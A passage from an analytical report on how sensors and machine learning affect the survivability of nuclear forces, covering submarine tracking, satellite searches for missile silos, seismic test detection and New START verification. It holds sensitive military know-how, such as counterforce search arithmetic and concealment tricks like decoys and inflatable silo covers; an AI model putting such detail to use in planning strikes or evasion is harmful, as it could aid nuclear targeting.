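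Roblin thinks many North Korean launchers would survive those first days, since North Korea has far more of them than Iraq ever had. The first days are also when North Korea would have most reason to use nuclear weapons. If it had 100 launchers, destroying 90 before they fired would be a far better result than anyone has achieved against Iran, but ten would remain, and the attacker would not know which carried nuclear warheads.

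## Finding missile submarines: Soviet boats in the Cold War and the oceans now

Most analysts consider missile submarines the hardest nuclear weapons to find. They are slower than mobile launchers, but they have millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in and are not confined to roads. Even so, the US Navy found and followed many Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War.

### Listening from the seabed

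Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, but sound can travel for hundreds of kilometres. At a certain depth in the deep ocean, sound moves more slowly than in the water above or below. Sound waves bend back towards that depth and can travel along it without losing energy to the surface or the seabed. In 1952 the US Navy laid a line of 40 hydrophones (underwater microphones) off the Bahamas to use this effect. After successful trials it built the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of hydrophones along the Atlantic and Pacific coasts.

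Sound from a distant submarine reaches each hydrophone on the line at a slightly different moment. Operators could listen in one direction at a time by delaying the signals to line them up and then adding them. Machines plotted the strength of each frequency on paper, and trained staff looked for the steady tones of rotating machinery. If two arrays detected the same submarine, their bearings crossed near its position. In July 1962 an array connected to a station in Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine thousands of kilometres away, as it entered the Atlantic between Greenland and Britain.

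At its peak, SOSUS could locate a submarine only to within a radius of about 97 kilometres, according to Finabel (2026), a European military research centre. Aircraft, ships or other submarines then had to search an area of nearly 30,000 square kilometres.

The network worked best against the early Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and carried short-range missiles, so they had to cross the Atlantic to threaten American cities. In August 1978 the Navy noticed two of them leaving their usual patrol areas, about 1,200 miles out, and approaching the coast. American commanders put more bombers on alert and moved some as far away as Texas. They did not confront the submarines, because that would have revealed how closely the Navy could follow them.

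### Trailing and the Soviet response

The Navy also stationed attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, near Soviet ports to follow missile submarines out to sea. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were" (Stefanick 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*). He said the Navy had attack submarines trailing the missile submarines at sea and could have seriously damaged the whole force at very short notice.

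The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence on submarines and mobile missiles was "far better than most knowledgeable experts have believed", and that second-strike forces have been much more vulnerable than people assume. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but expects critics to object to how often they write "likely", "could have" and "suggestive". Long and Green's hedging is reasonable, since much of the evidence consists of recollections and partly declassified files. This material supports the claim that the Navy tracked many boats well, but not a precise figure for how many it could have sunk before they fired.

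The Soviet Union adapted from the 1970s by building submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from Soviet home waters, so the boats no longer had to pass the arrays. The navy kept them in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, where ships, aircraft and attack submarines could protect them. Western analysts called these areas bastions. A 1972 CIA paper judged that the Soviet Navy knew of American proposals to trail its missile submarines and expected to meet Western submarines on the routes to the open sea. One countermeasure was "delousing", in which friendly forces search the water behind a departing submarine for anything following it.

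Soviet submarines also became quieter. The noise levels of the Akula, an attack submarine of the 1980s, largely overlapped with those of the main American class. The United States announced in its Maritime Strategy of 1986 that it would send attack submarines into the bastions in a war. It had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 by 2022.

Concealment failed for Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy, had to pass through watched waters and faced an enemy with a large technical lead. Western missile submarines stayed hidden in the same years, and the CIA thought the Soviet Navy probably regarded trailing them as a "risky and unworkable scheme". Stefanick considers it very unlikely that the United States will regain its old acoustic advantage over Russia or gain a similar one over China.

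### Faint sounds in a noisy sea

A hydrophone picks up the submarine along with waves, rain, animals and ships across the region. The amount of the submarine's sound that reaches the hydrophone depends on the water's temperature and depth and on the seabed. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can change the sound energy that arrives by a factor of 100 to 1,000 (20 to 30 decibels). Noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

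Stefanick reproduces Chinese naval researchers' estimates of how far away American sensors could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands.

| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrophones towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Seabed array | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Two seabed arrays would nearly cover the strait in the best conditions for detecting a slow submarine, but it would take 25 in the worst. Submarines are also getting harder to detect in many places. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas studied, and shipping noise in the Barents Sea rose about tenfold over a recent ten-year period. Missile submarines can now be so hard to hear that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

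Active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, works even against a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it has time to leave.

Both methods produce false positives. If software checked the sound from each of 1,000 hydrophones every five seconds, it would make about 17 million checks a day. Even a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about 17 false contacts daily.

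### After the contact

A submarine moving at five knots covers 120 nautical miles in 24 hours. A day after an exact contact, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 45,000 square nautical miles (π × 120²), which is larger than England. If the contact was a SOSUS position, uncertain by 97 kilometres, the circle would cover about 93,000 square nautical miles.

Stefanick calculates how long ten American attack submarines would take to search for five missile submarines in a bastion of three million square kilometres. The calculation favours the searchers by assuming that each missile submarine stays in its own fifth of the area, that the Americans know the boundaries, that nobody interferes with them, and that they detect everything within ten kilometres with no false alarms. At ten kilometres an hour, one searcher covers 200 square kilometres an hour, so the two assigned to each region would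 need about 63 days to sweep its 600,000 square kilometres.

If the missile submarines stayed still, the searchers would then have found them all. But a moving submarine can drift into water that the searchers have already covered, so the chance of finding it follows a different rule:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−area swept ÷ area of the region)

After 63 days the area swept equals the area of the region, and the chance of having found a given submarine is 63%. Reaching 95% takes three times as long, about six months. The chance of having found all five submarines is about 10% after 60 days and 77% after 180 days.

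If machine learning doubled sonar's detection range, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10% to 45%. Doubling the range would require the software to recognise a signal between a quarter and a half as strong, depending on how the sound spreads. The defender could cancel the gain by making its submarines quieter by the same factor.

### What machine learning can add

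The most obvious use of machine learning is to classify sounds. Software turns a few seconds of sound into an image of frequency against time, and a classifier sorts these images as it would sort photographs. This could spare analysts from looking through recordings that contain only fishing boats. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, argued in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have enough good sensors but too much data for people to sort through.

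A program can also combine readings from sensors that are too weak to be useful separately. Suppose each of ten hydrophones gives a reading that is three times as likely if a submarine is present. If their errors were independent, the ten readings would multiply the odds of a submarine by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. In practice the gain is smaller, because a trawler that produces a submarine-like reading on one hydrophone will probably do the same on its neighbours. The sensors also have to send raw recordings to a central computer instead of short reports of detections, which is easy over a seabed cable but hard for a drone in mid-ocean.

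None of this recovers a signal that the noise has completely covered. Longer recordings and larger arrays help separate signal from noise, but the submarine moves and the water keeps changing, which limits how much data a program can usefully combine. A tracking program links successive contacts into a path, but if false contacts are too dense, it also links them into convincing paths. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that beyond a certain density of false contacts, the program loses the real submarine even with unlimited computing power.

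In published tests, AI still performs worse on weak sonar signals. Sanchez nevertheless concludes that AI applied to passive sonar is the only technology in the debate that improves detection, and that the improvement is evolutionary.

### Tests on ferries and tugs

Most recent open research uses recordings of ordinary ships. The largest collections come from Ocean Networks Canada, a scientific observatory off British Columbia. Merchant ships, unlike missile submarines, broadcast their identity and position by radio, so researchers can match each recording to a ship without listening to it.

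Classification results look much better when the same ships appear in both the training and test data, because the classifier can recognise a particular ship instead of learning what tankers sound like. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in three collections.

| Collection | Accuracy with ships shared between training and test | Accuracy with no ships shared |
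|---|---|---|
| DeepShip (four types of ship) | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD (four types and background noise) | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip (four types and background noise) | 82.6% | 66.5% |

The ships in UniqueShip were within two kilometres of the hydrophone, and their crews had no reason to keep them quiet. Doubling the number of different ships in the training data added about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, while doubling the hours of sound added only about one. If the gain from adding ships continued at the same rate, the classifier would need recordings of about 1.6 million ships to approach 90% accuracy. No navy has many submarines to record, so a submarine classifier would have to improve mostly in some other way.

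Recognising a known vessel may be more useful to a navy. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *ONCship*, assembled 4,521 hours of recordings and trained models to tell individual ships apart. The models' top prediction was correct about 53% of the time, and the correct ship was among their top five about 69% of the time. A navy that had recorded a rival's submarine leaving port might identify it later in the same way if the second recording was clear enough.

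Other researchers work with much less data. The classifier in *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) was trained on 90 recordings made off north-west Spain in 2012 and 2013. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026) describes adapting models built for human speech, which were already trained on far more audio, but the test clips came from the same Spanish collection and from DeepShip.

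Navies have secret recordings of submarines, so their classifiers probably recognise submarines better than public classifiers do. But navies are unlikely to have many recordings of a rival's newest boat on a quiet patrol, because it is designed to avoid being heard.

### Uncrewed search

Uncrewed underwater vehicles could take sensors to places where sending a crew would be risky or too expensive. Machine learning can help them steer around obstacles, divide an area between them and decide which contact to investigate. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China is pursuing both large vehicles and small, cheap ones, in line with a wider shift towards large numbers of low-cost weapons.

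Underwater vehicles lack the endurance to follow a submarine for a whole patrol. Chinese researchers calculated that a large vehicle with an improved power source could travel for about 12 days, covering 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour. Following one submarine through a ten-week patrol would take at least six such vehicles in turn, and each would have to be in the right place to take over. Stefanick assumes that vehicles could signal to each other over ten kilometres at most. Covering ten million square kilometres of ocean at that spacing would take about 100,000 vehicles, which Stefanick dismisses as impractical.

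That figure depends heavily on the ten kilometres. A vehicle that could release a buoy and call for relief by satellite would need far fewer others nearby, though the radio signal might give the pursuit away. At an assumed $5 million each, 100,000 vehicles would cost $500 billion. Pimpale thinks costs could fall tenfold, which would bring this down to $50 billion. A rich state could afford that, but it would still need vehicles quiet enough to follow a missile submarine unnoticed.

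### Magnetism, lasers and radar

Aircraft can detect a submarine from about a kilometre away by the distortion its steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion falls with the cube of the distance, so at six kilometres, the range some developers claim for new quantum sensors, it is 216 times weaker. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* concludes that such sensors will not make missile submarines vulnerable enough to threaten deterrence. Even a range of six kilometres would help mainly in a strait or in confirming a sonar contact.

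Chinese scientists have proposed a satellite called Guanlan that would shine a laser into the upper ocean, describing it as a step towards a "transparent ocean". It is designed for oceanography, which does not require frequent passes over the same place. Clouds block lasers, and they cover 50% to nearly 80% of the Taiwan Strait. To hit a submarine with three pulses in one pass, the satellite would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second, and anything ten metres across would look like a target.

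Synthetic-aperture radar works through cloud, and a submarine's wake sometimes changes the surface enough to appear in the image. American and Soviet scientists studied this for decades. More recently, Chinese researchers simulated this kind of detection and found that the chance of success drops sharply in strong wind or when the submarine is slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are usually both.

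Other Chinese claims are much bolder. In a 2025 study reported in Chen's *AI could cut submarines' survival chance*, a team led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute said an AI system could reduce a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. A helicopter can search only the water around it, so the figure probably applies to the end of a hunt, when the searcher already knows roughly where the submarine is. The Guardian describes much of the news about such technologies as speculative and says most of it comes from China.

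China is nevertheless building underwater sensors. In 2017 its state media announced a plan to spend more than two billion renminbi (about $300 million) on a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a more ambitious plan for a five-layer network across several seas and oceans. The parts nearer China are more credible because it can connect them to shore by cable and protect them.

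### The transparent-ocean debate

*Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (Australian National University, 2020), is the best-known prediction that submarines will lose their concealment. It concluded that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s and that efforts to avoid detection might not keep up. According to Asia Times, the engineer David Stupples expects AI to combine data from many kinds of sensor, operate without fatigue and learn to predict where submarines will go.

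Stefanick disagrees, both about the next 20 years and about the period beyond, mainly because the same technology helps the side that is hiding. A state can install hydrophones, mines and drones near its own coast far more cheaply than an enemy can maintain them across an ocean. Classifiers also work better there, because the state can record the local background noise all year. If these defences find an intruding attack submarine at twice the rate that the intruder finds the missile submarine, the intruder is found first two times out of three. Decoys can be as simple as a loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine. Russia has designed an uncrewed vehicle, Surrogat, that imitates a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres.

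A witness told the UK Parliament that NASA had once combined several sensors to see everything in a small area about 25 miles off a coast, but that nobody could do this across an entire ocean.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since much of the 2050s lies beyond the 20 years Stefanick considers. Sanchez also limits the reassurance to fleets that are survivable now. Stefanick and Sanchez's strongest argument is that an ocean-wide network would be large and visible, giving its targets years to respond. That argument would be weaker if AI greatly shortened the time needed to design and build such a network. Stefanick considers how AI could process sonar data but not how it could speed up research and production.

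### One submarine or a whole fleet

An attacker planning a disarming strike needs to know where all the missile submarines are at the same moment. Suppose it follows five of them, each trail has a 5% chance of failing on any day, and finding a lost submarine takes ten days. Each trail then lasts 20 days on average, so the attacker is following any particular submarine two-thirds of the time, but all five at once only 13% of the time ((2/3)⁵).

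An attacker that could choose when to strike might wait for such a day. In a crisis it would have less choice, and the other side would be sending more submarines to sea.

The United States is in the strongest position to keep its submarines hidden. They are probably the quietest in the world and can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres, so a search like the one in Stefanick's example would take about ten times as long. Russia's newest boats may be nearly as quiet, but its fleet relies on the bastions. Russian patrols usually stay under the protection of the Northern Fleet, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025).

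China's submarines have been louder, though estimates conflict, and to reach the open Pacific they must pass through straits that the United States and Japan watch. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that they were still too quiet to find with certainty once a crisis had begun. He therefore wanted the Navy to follow each one from port. Assigning ten attack submarines to this task would use a fifth of the American force when the Navy would also want them near Taiwan.

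Unlike the United States, Britain has only four missile submarines and normally keeps one on patrol. All four leave from the same Scottish base through narrow waters. In the example above, an enemy would be following the one boat on patrol two days out of three. If Britain had two boats on patrol, the enemy would be following both only 44% of the time. Rather than add a second boat, Britain plans to watch the approaches more closely. According to the UK Defence Journal, its navy expected to have the first sensors of a new network, Atlantic Net, in the water by the end of 2026, partly to protect the submarines' patrol areas.

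## Watching foreign programmes: from the missile gap to China's silo fields

Silos, factories and test sites do not move, unlike submarines and mobile launchers, so a government can spend months counting them and go back to check. These counts give an attacker its target list, but they have also calmed fears of weapons that did not exist.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. American intelligence agencies could not count the missiles that might follow, so they based their estimates on what Soviet industry could build. That December they thought the Soviet Union might have 500 missiles by about 1962. In February 1960 they lowered the forecast to between 140 and 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, which was still more than the United States expected to have. John F. Kennedy campaigned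 for president that year on the "missile gap".

The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for early Soviet air defences to reach, had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. Its pictures showed no intercontinental missiles outside the test sites, but they covered only a fraction of the country, so people who believed in the missile gap could argue that the missiles were somewhere else. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2.

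Corona, the first American photographic satellite, succeeded that August. It dropped its film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in mid-air over the Pacific. The film in the first capsule covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, though anything smaller than about 12 metres was a blur. The images were still sharp enough to find the early Soviet missiles, which needed huge launch sites with their own railway lines. By September 1961, after several more flights, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about half a dozen.

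The satellite pictures removed one reason for building missiles, but they also made a disarming strike look possible. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that satellite photography had proved American guesses wrong, and that the country had been building weapons it did not need. But Kennedy's government had gone on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew that the gap was in America's favour. In the same month as the new estimate, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen wrote a paper on how a limited surprise attack might destroy the small Soviet force.

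Satellites calmed the competition more clearly once both countries had large forces. The first American-Soviet limits on missiles, agreed in 1972, applied to launchers because satellites could count silos and submarine tubes but not missiles in a warehouse. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes the second agreement, SALT II, as the best precedent for monitoring from a distance. The US Senate never ratified it, yet both countries observed it from 1979 to 1986, monitoring each other with satellites, spies and intercepted signals. They also promised not to hide their weapons from each other's satellites.

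### Three fields in the desert

Sixty years after Corona, people outside government could do similar work with commercial satellite images. In June 2021 the Washington Post reported that Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, had found 119 silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China. Eveleth had spotted them in images from the American company Planet. In July Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen announced a second field near Hami, and in August Rod Lee of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute announced a third near Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia. By later counts, the three fields had about 120, 110 and 90 silos, or about 320 in all.

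Several signs helped analysts identify the silos. Many of the holes had dome-shaped covers like those analysts had already seen at Jilantai, a missile training area where China had built a few silos. The holes lay about three kilometres apart in a grid, far enough apart that one warhead could not destroy two of them. Roads and cable trenches connected them. The digging is also hard to miss. Morić and Korda calculate that an American Minuteman silo, 24 metres deep and almost eight metres across, produces about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. At that size, 320 silos would produce around 350,000 cubic metres.

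Some Chinese commentators said the sites were wind farms. This was partly true, since an analyst whose work SpaceNews describes looked back through a year of radar images of one area and found man-made objects that turned out to be wind turbines, but the silos were real too.

Work at Yumen had begun more than a year before the announcement. American intelligence agencies probably knew about the fields earlier, but the pictures had been available to everyone else for months before somebody looked in the right place. Machine learning is well suited to shortening that kind of delay.

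It helps much less in telling whether a silo holds a missile, because a closed lid looks the same either way. Even when the lid is open, the best ordinary commercial images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, may not show whether a missile is inside. Morić and Korda show a picture of a submarine with its hatches open, in which five bumps could be missile canisters or just protective seals. Government satellites capture finer detail. A classified picture that President Trump posted in 2019 revealed that American ones could distinguish details of about ten centimetres.

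An easier method is to watch for loading. Putting a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours and requires cranes and large vehicles, which are visible in much coarser images. If an optical satellite passes every four hours and has a 50% chance of clear sky each time, it has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one clear image during loading. Radar satellites can see through cloud. But an analyst who sees a crane may not know whether the crew is installing a missile, removing one or doing maintenance.

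The Pentagon judges that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos, so the silos could hold anywhere from about 100 missiles to 320. An attacker that did not know which silos were empty would have to target all 320, which would take 640 warheads at two per silo.

### How a learned search works

Air-defence missile sites are a good test for automatic search because many have a distinctive ring of four to six launch pads. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri trained a neural network, a common type of machine learning program, to find them in south-eastern China. They had only 94 pictures of known sites elsewhere in the country. For each one they added four pictures of ground five kilometres away, so that the network would learn to recognise the site and not the surrounding landscape. Shifting, turning and flipping the pictures gave them about 4.5 million training examples.

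They then divided about 90,000 square kilometres into 19.7 million overlapping squares. The network flagged about 93,000 of these with at least 99% confidence. A real site usually sets off several neighbouring squares, so another program merged nearby detections into about 2,100 candidates and ranked them by the strength of each group. People reviewed the candidates in ranked order and accepted or rejected each one.

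This review took an average of 42 minutes, 81 times faster than searching the whole area by eye, according to the follow-up study by Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*. The reviewers, who were beginners, found about 86% of the area's 16 sites, and about 95% of the sites they accepted were real. This roughly matched the results of more experienced people who had searched without the network. The 42 minutes exclude the hours of computing and the work of collecting examples. One site never reached the reviewers. The network had detected it, but the merging program discarded the detection as a stray because no neighbouring squares had been flagged.

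Fewer than 1% of the 2,100 candidates were real sites, because false detections usually outnumber real ones when targets are rare. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a 99% accurate classifier would make 88,000 errors when searching 10,000 square kilometres of detailed images. A newer network reduced the candidates to 354, including all 16 sites. The team then trained separate networks to look for the parts of a site, such as launch pads and missile vehicles.

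| Method | Real sites found (of 16) | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Newer network alone | 16 | 338 |
| With parts, set to miss nothing | 16 | 39 |
| With parts, set for fewest errors overall | 15 | 11 |

The last two rows probably overstate how well the methods work. The researchers tried over 200 combinations of methods and reported the best ones, and with only 16 sites in the area, some combinations would have done well by luck.

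The main improvement in systems published in 2025 and 2026 is that they need less preparation. In *Lens*, Akbari Asanjan, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2026) describe a program that needs no labelled examples. A general-purpose network converts each patch of ground into a list of numbers, and patches that look alike get similar lists. The user clicks on one patch, and the program returns those with the closest lists. It indexed 1.31 million patches, covering about 34,000 square kilometres, in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. *EarthEmbeddingExplorer* (2026) presents a free web tool that searches images of the whole world by text, picture or place, and *Zero-Shot Satellite Image Retrieval through Joint Embeddings* (2026) describes a similar search that takes plain-language queries.

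Lens's accuracy is less impressive. It averaged 0.39 out of 1 for finding eight types of land cover, on a measure that combines the share of targets found with the share of finds that are correct. Its test images had ten-metre pixels, so a silo lid would fill less than one pixel, though the cleared ground around it would be visible.

A specialised model can score much better in a test but still produce many false positives in a large search. *MilChat* (Köksal and Alatan, 2025) reports that its model found over 80% of the air-defence sites in a test, and that 98% of its detections were correct. But 203 of the 303 test pictures showed such sites, and the scores imply about three false positives among the 100 civilian pictures. At that rate, the model would find perhaps 13 of the 16 real sites in the Missouri search, along with about 2,000 false positives among the 66,000 image tiles.

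In a search for fixed sites, 2,000 false positives are only an inconvenience. One person working at the speed of the Missouri reviewers could clear them in an hour, and the sites would still be there, whereas a mobile launcher might have moved. A government could repeat such a search every month, and monthly searches would probably have revealed the silos near Yumen much sooner.

### MizarVision

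Private companies can now do this to the United States too. On 20 February 2026, eight days before the war with Iran began, a Chinese company called MizarVision began publishing labelled satellite images of American forces in the Middle East. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine* reports that the company has fewer than 200 employees and uses AI to identify equipment. Its images showed 11 F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base and seven radar aircraft at a Saudi one. FlightGlobal reports that the company also located both American aircraft carriers in the region, partly by combining images with public flight-tracking data.

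MizarVision mostly analyses satellite images taken by others. It does not disclose its sources, but the images may have come from Jilin-1, a Chinese network of more than 100 satellites, or from Western companies. An American congressman cited reports in a letter that some came from the European company Airbus, according to a Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes much bolder claims from MizarVision's website, such as tracking the transport of American missiles in Asia "in real time", but nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

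Accounts also conflict on whether Iran used the images. NDTV found no confirmed evidence that it did, although Iran later struck several of the bases shown. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026) cites an April ABC News report in which American defence intelligence said that Iran had used them. Iran already knew where the large bases were, so a strike on one is weak evidence that it used the images. Recent images would have been more useful for learning which aircraft were parked there that week, or where a mobile radar was.

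The images show that governments no longer have a monopoly on the kind of image labelling and comparison that intelligence agencies used to do. They do not show that a small company could find a concealed missile, because aircraft in the open and carriers at sea are easy to identify and the United States was making little effort to hide them.

### Listening for nuclear tests

Cameras cannot see underground nuclear tests, but seismic stations can detect the shaking they cause. A worldwide network of these stations monitors for violations of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996 but which has never entered into force. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake is a slip between two masses of rock and produces relatively more side-to-side motion. A classifier can learn this difference from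 seismic recordings.

Kharita, Denolle and Hutko (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, tested several classifiers on recordings from the north-western United States. The best one sorted earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as landslides, and noise with over 92% accuracy. The best older method, which relied on features chosen by people, reached 89%. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) reports 93.5% accuracy across seven types of event, including nuclear explosions. An average like this can hide poor results for nuclear explosions, which are the rarest type and the one that matters most here.

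Even a much better classifier could not identify secret nuclear tests by itself. If it mistook 1% of 20,000 detectable earthquakes for explosions, it would raise 200 false alarms in a year with perhaps one secret test or none. Most of the real explosions would be quarry blasts. Analysts therefore also consider an event's depth and location, and look for radioactive gas. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, report that the test-ban organisation already uses machine learning to combine seismic readings with sound and radioactivity measurements.

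Analysts have to establish that an event happened before they can ask what caused it. The automatic system groups signals from different stations into a supposed event, but the signals are often unrelated. In the data used in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026), experts rejected more than 58% of the events the system proposed.

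The experts pay attention to stations that recorded nothing, which the automatic system ignores. Suppose a real event of a given size would have a 90% chance of registering at each of three nearby stations. If those chances are independent, all three would miss it only once in 1,000 times, so three stations with no signal are strong evidence that the event is false. Cohen and colleagues built this reasoning into a simple classifier whose decisions an expert can check, which is valuable when a government might use the result to accuse another.

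### What New START's inspectors did

The most detailed information about American and Russian weapons came from exchanges under the New START treaty, not from satellites or seismometers. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their weapons and where they kept them, and they notified each other of changes in between. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number.

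Inspectors could make 18 visits a year to check samples of these lists. The Federation of American Scientists explains that on one type of visit, inspectors went to bases with deployed weapons, counted the missiles or bombers, and then checked the number of warheads on one of them. The host removed the nose of the missile and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the bumps under the cover. They could use radiation detectors to confirm the host's declaration that an object was non-nuclear.

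Most of this had stopped before the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspections ended during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, citing the pandemic and restrictions on its inspectors' travel. Schneider (2022), in *Trust Without Verification*, called the explanation "clearly bogus". In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) points out that two years earlier Russia had argued that arms control could not be separated from the war in Ukraine. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames that war and American worries about China's build-up for the failure to extend the treaty.

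The treaty's expiry ended its limits and its ban on interfering with the other side's satellites. A 1988 agreement still requires the two countries to announce missile tests.

### Satellites in place of inspectors

Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement that would keep New START's limits and verify them by satellite. They call their approach "cooperative technical means" because each side would help the other observe by satellite. Russia opposes inspectors at its bases, and an arrangement without them would be easier to negotiate.

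The inspecting country would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the lid as a satellite passed. The host would also take the cover off a missile's nose in the open air so that the warheads could be checked. Bombers and mobile launchers in their garrisons would carry painted codes large enough to read from orbit. Radar satellites would watch the air bases in all weather while a classifier counted the bombers. When the sky cleared, a sharper camera would read the codes. Software would compare successive radar images of warhead stores to find tiny changes in the ground. The host could make traffic easier to detect by covering the access roads with compacted sand or laying chains across them.

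Remote checks could be more frequent than on-site inspections because they disturb a base less. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on 30 of its 300 missiles. Ten on-site inspections a year, each of one missile chosen at random, have about a 65% chance of catching at least one of the 30. Forty equally reliable remote checks would have almost a 99% chance. If the satellite detected the extra warheads only half the time, the chance would still be 87%.

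The calculation assumes that the host cannot remove extra warheads after learning which missile the other side has chosen and before showing it. Satellites also cannot tell a real warhead from a dummy. Morić and Korda accept this and say that remote counts would set an upper limit on the number of real warheads, since a country gains little by declaring dummies as warheads. Weapons in storage are a harder problem, because a few warheads in an ordinary lorry would probably go undetected.

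Some evidence suggests that distant monitoring can catch large violations. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia stopped sending data, the US State Department concluded "with high confidence" that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the limits. But American analysts were comparing what they saw with the results of years of inspections and with lists Russia had provided. That knowledge becomes less useful as Russia changes its forces, and the United States never had comparable knowledge about China.

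AI has a modest part in the plan, sorting images, counting aircraft and flagging unusual traffic for people to examine. The hardest steps would depend on a government agreeing to open a silo, which it might refuse to do because the same openness would help an attacker. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines this trade-off between transparency and security, which is worst for a state with few weapons. The United States would gain little from learning the exact position of one more Russian silo, but an attacker who knew which Chinese silos were full could ignore the rest.

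### Hiding, faking and switching off

Covers meant to hide construction can attract attention, as the domes over the Chinese silos did. Covers can also cause disputes when nobody is cheating. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained about shelters that the United States had put over Minuteman silos during construction, which the United States said were protection from the weather. Now that New START has ended, neither Russia nor the United States has to explain such a cover.

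A state could also build fake sites. A convincing fake silo needs a hole, a lid, roads and regular visits from heavy vehicles, so it would cost a good part of what a real one does. Faking the contents is cheaper. Morić and Korda mention inflatable objects that could make a silo look loaded and covers that could make it look empty. Training a classifier on real silos would not equip it to detect either trick, and a person looking at the same picture might do no better.

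Allison and Herzog worry more about countries secretly building their first bomb, because the final assembly can take place in a small laboratory. A large arsenal is much harder to hide. Allison and Herzog argue that commercial AI will steadily improve the tools for concealment, while governments improve detection only in jumps after a crisis, as happened with Corona and again after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In their model, detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20 on an abstract scale. They chose those numbers, so the model illustrates the argument but cannot predict when concealment would overtake detection.

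Fake pictures are even cheaper to make. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) warns that AI can now produce convincing satellite images, and that methods for detecting fake faces do not work on them because those methods rely on signs such as unnatural blinking. An intelligence agency with its own satellites knows where its pictures came from, but journalists and independent analysts are more exposed. Their best protection is to buy a picture of the same place from a second company.

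Commercial satellite images may not be available to buy during a war. In October 2001 the US government bought exclusive rights to images of Afghanistan from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. In March 2025 it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to the American commercial images it had been supplying. Such limits can protect troops, but they do not apply to Chinese satellites, and they leave the public with fewer ways to check what governments say. If Russia and the United States came to rely on commercial images to verify a treaty, either could lose access to them in a crisis, when a rumour of missiles being loaded would be most dangerous.

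## Defending a country against long-range missiles: from the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

An attacker that has destroyed most of an opponent's nuclear weapons still needs missile defence to stop the rest after launch. The United States has tried since the 1950s to defend its whole territory, but its current defences could stop a handful of missiles at best. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger system, now called Golden Dome.

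### Boost, midcourse and terminal phases

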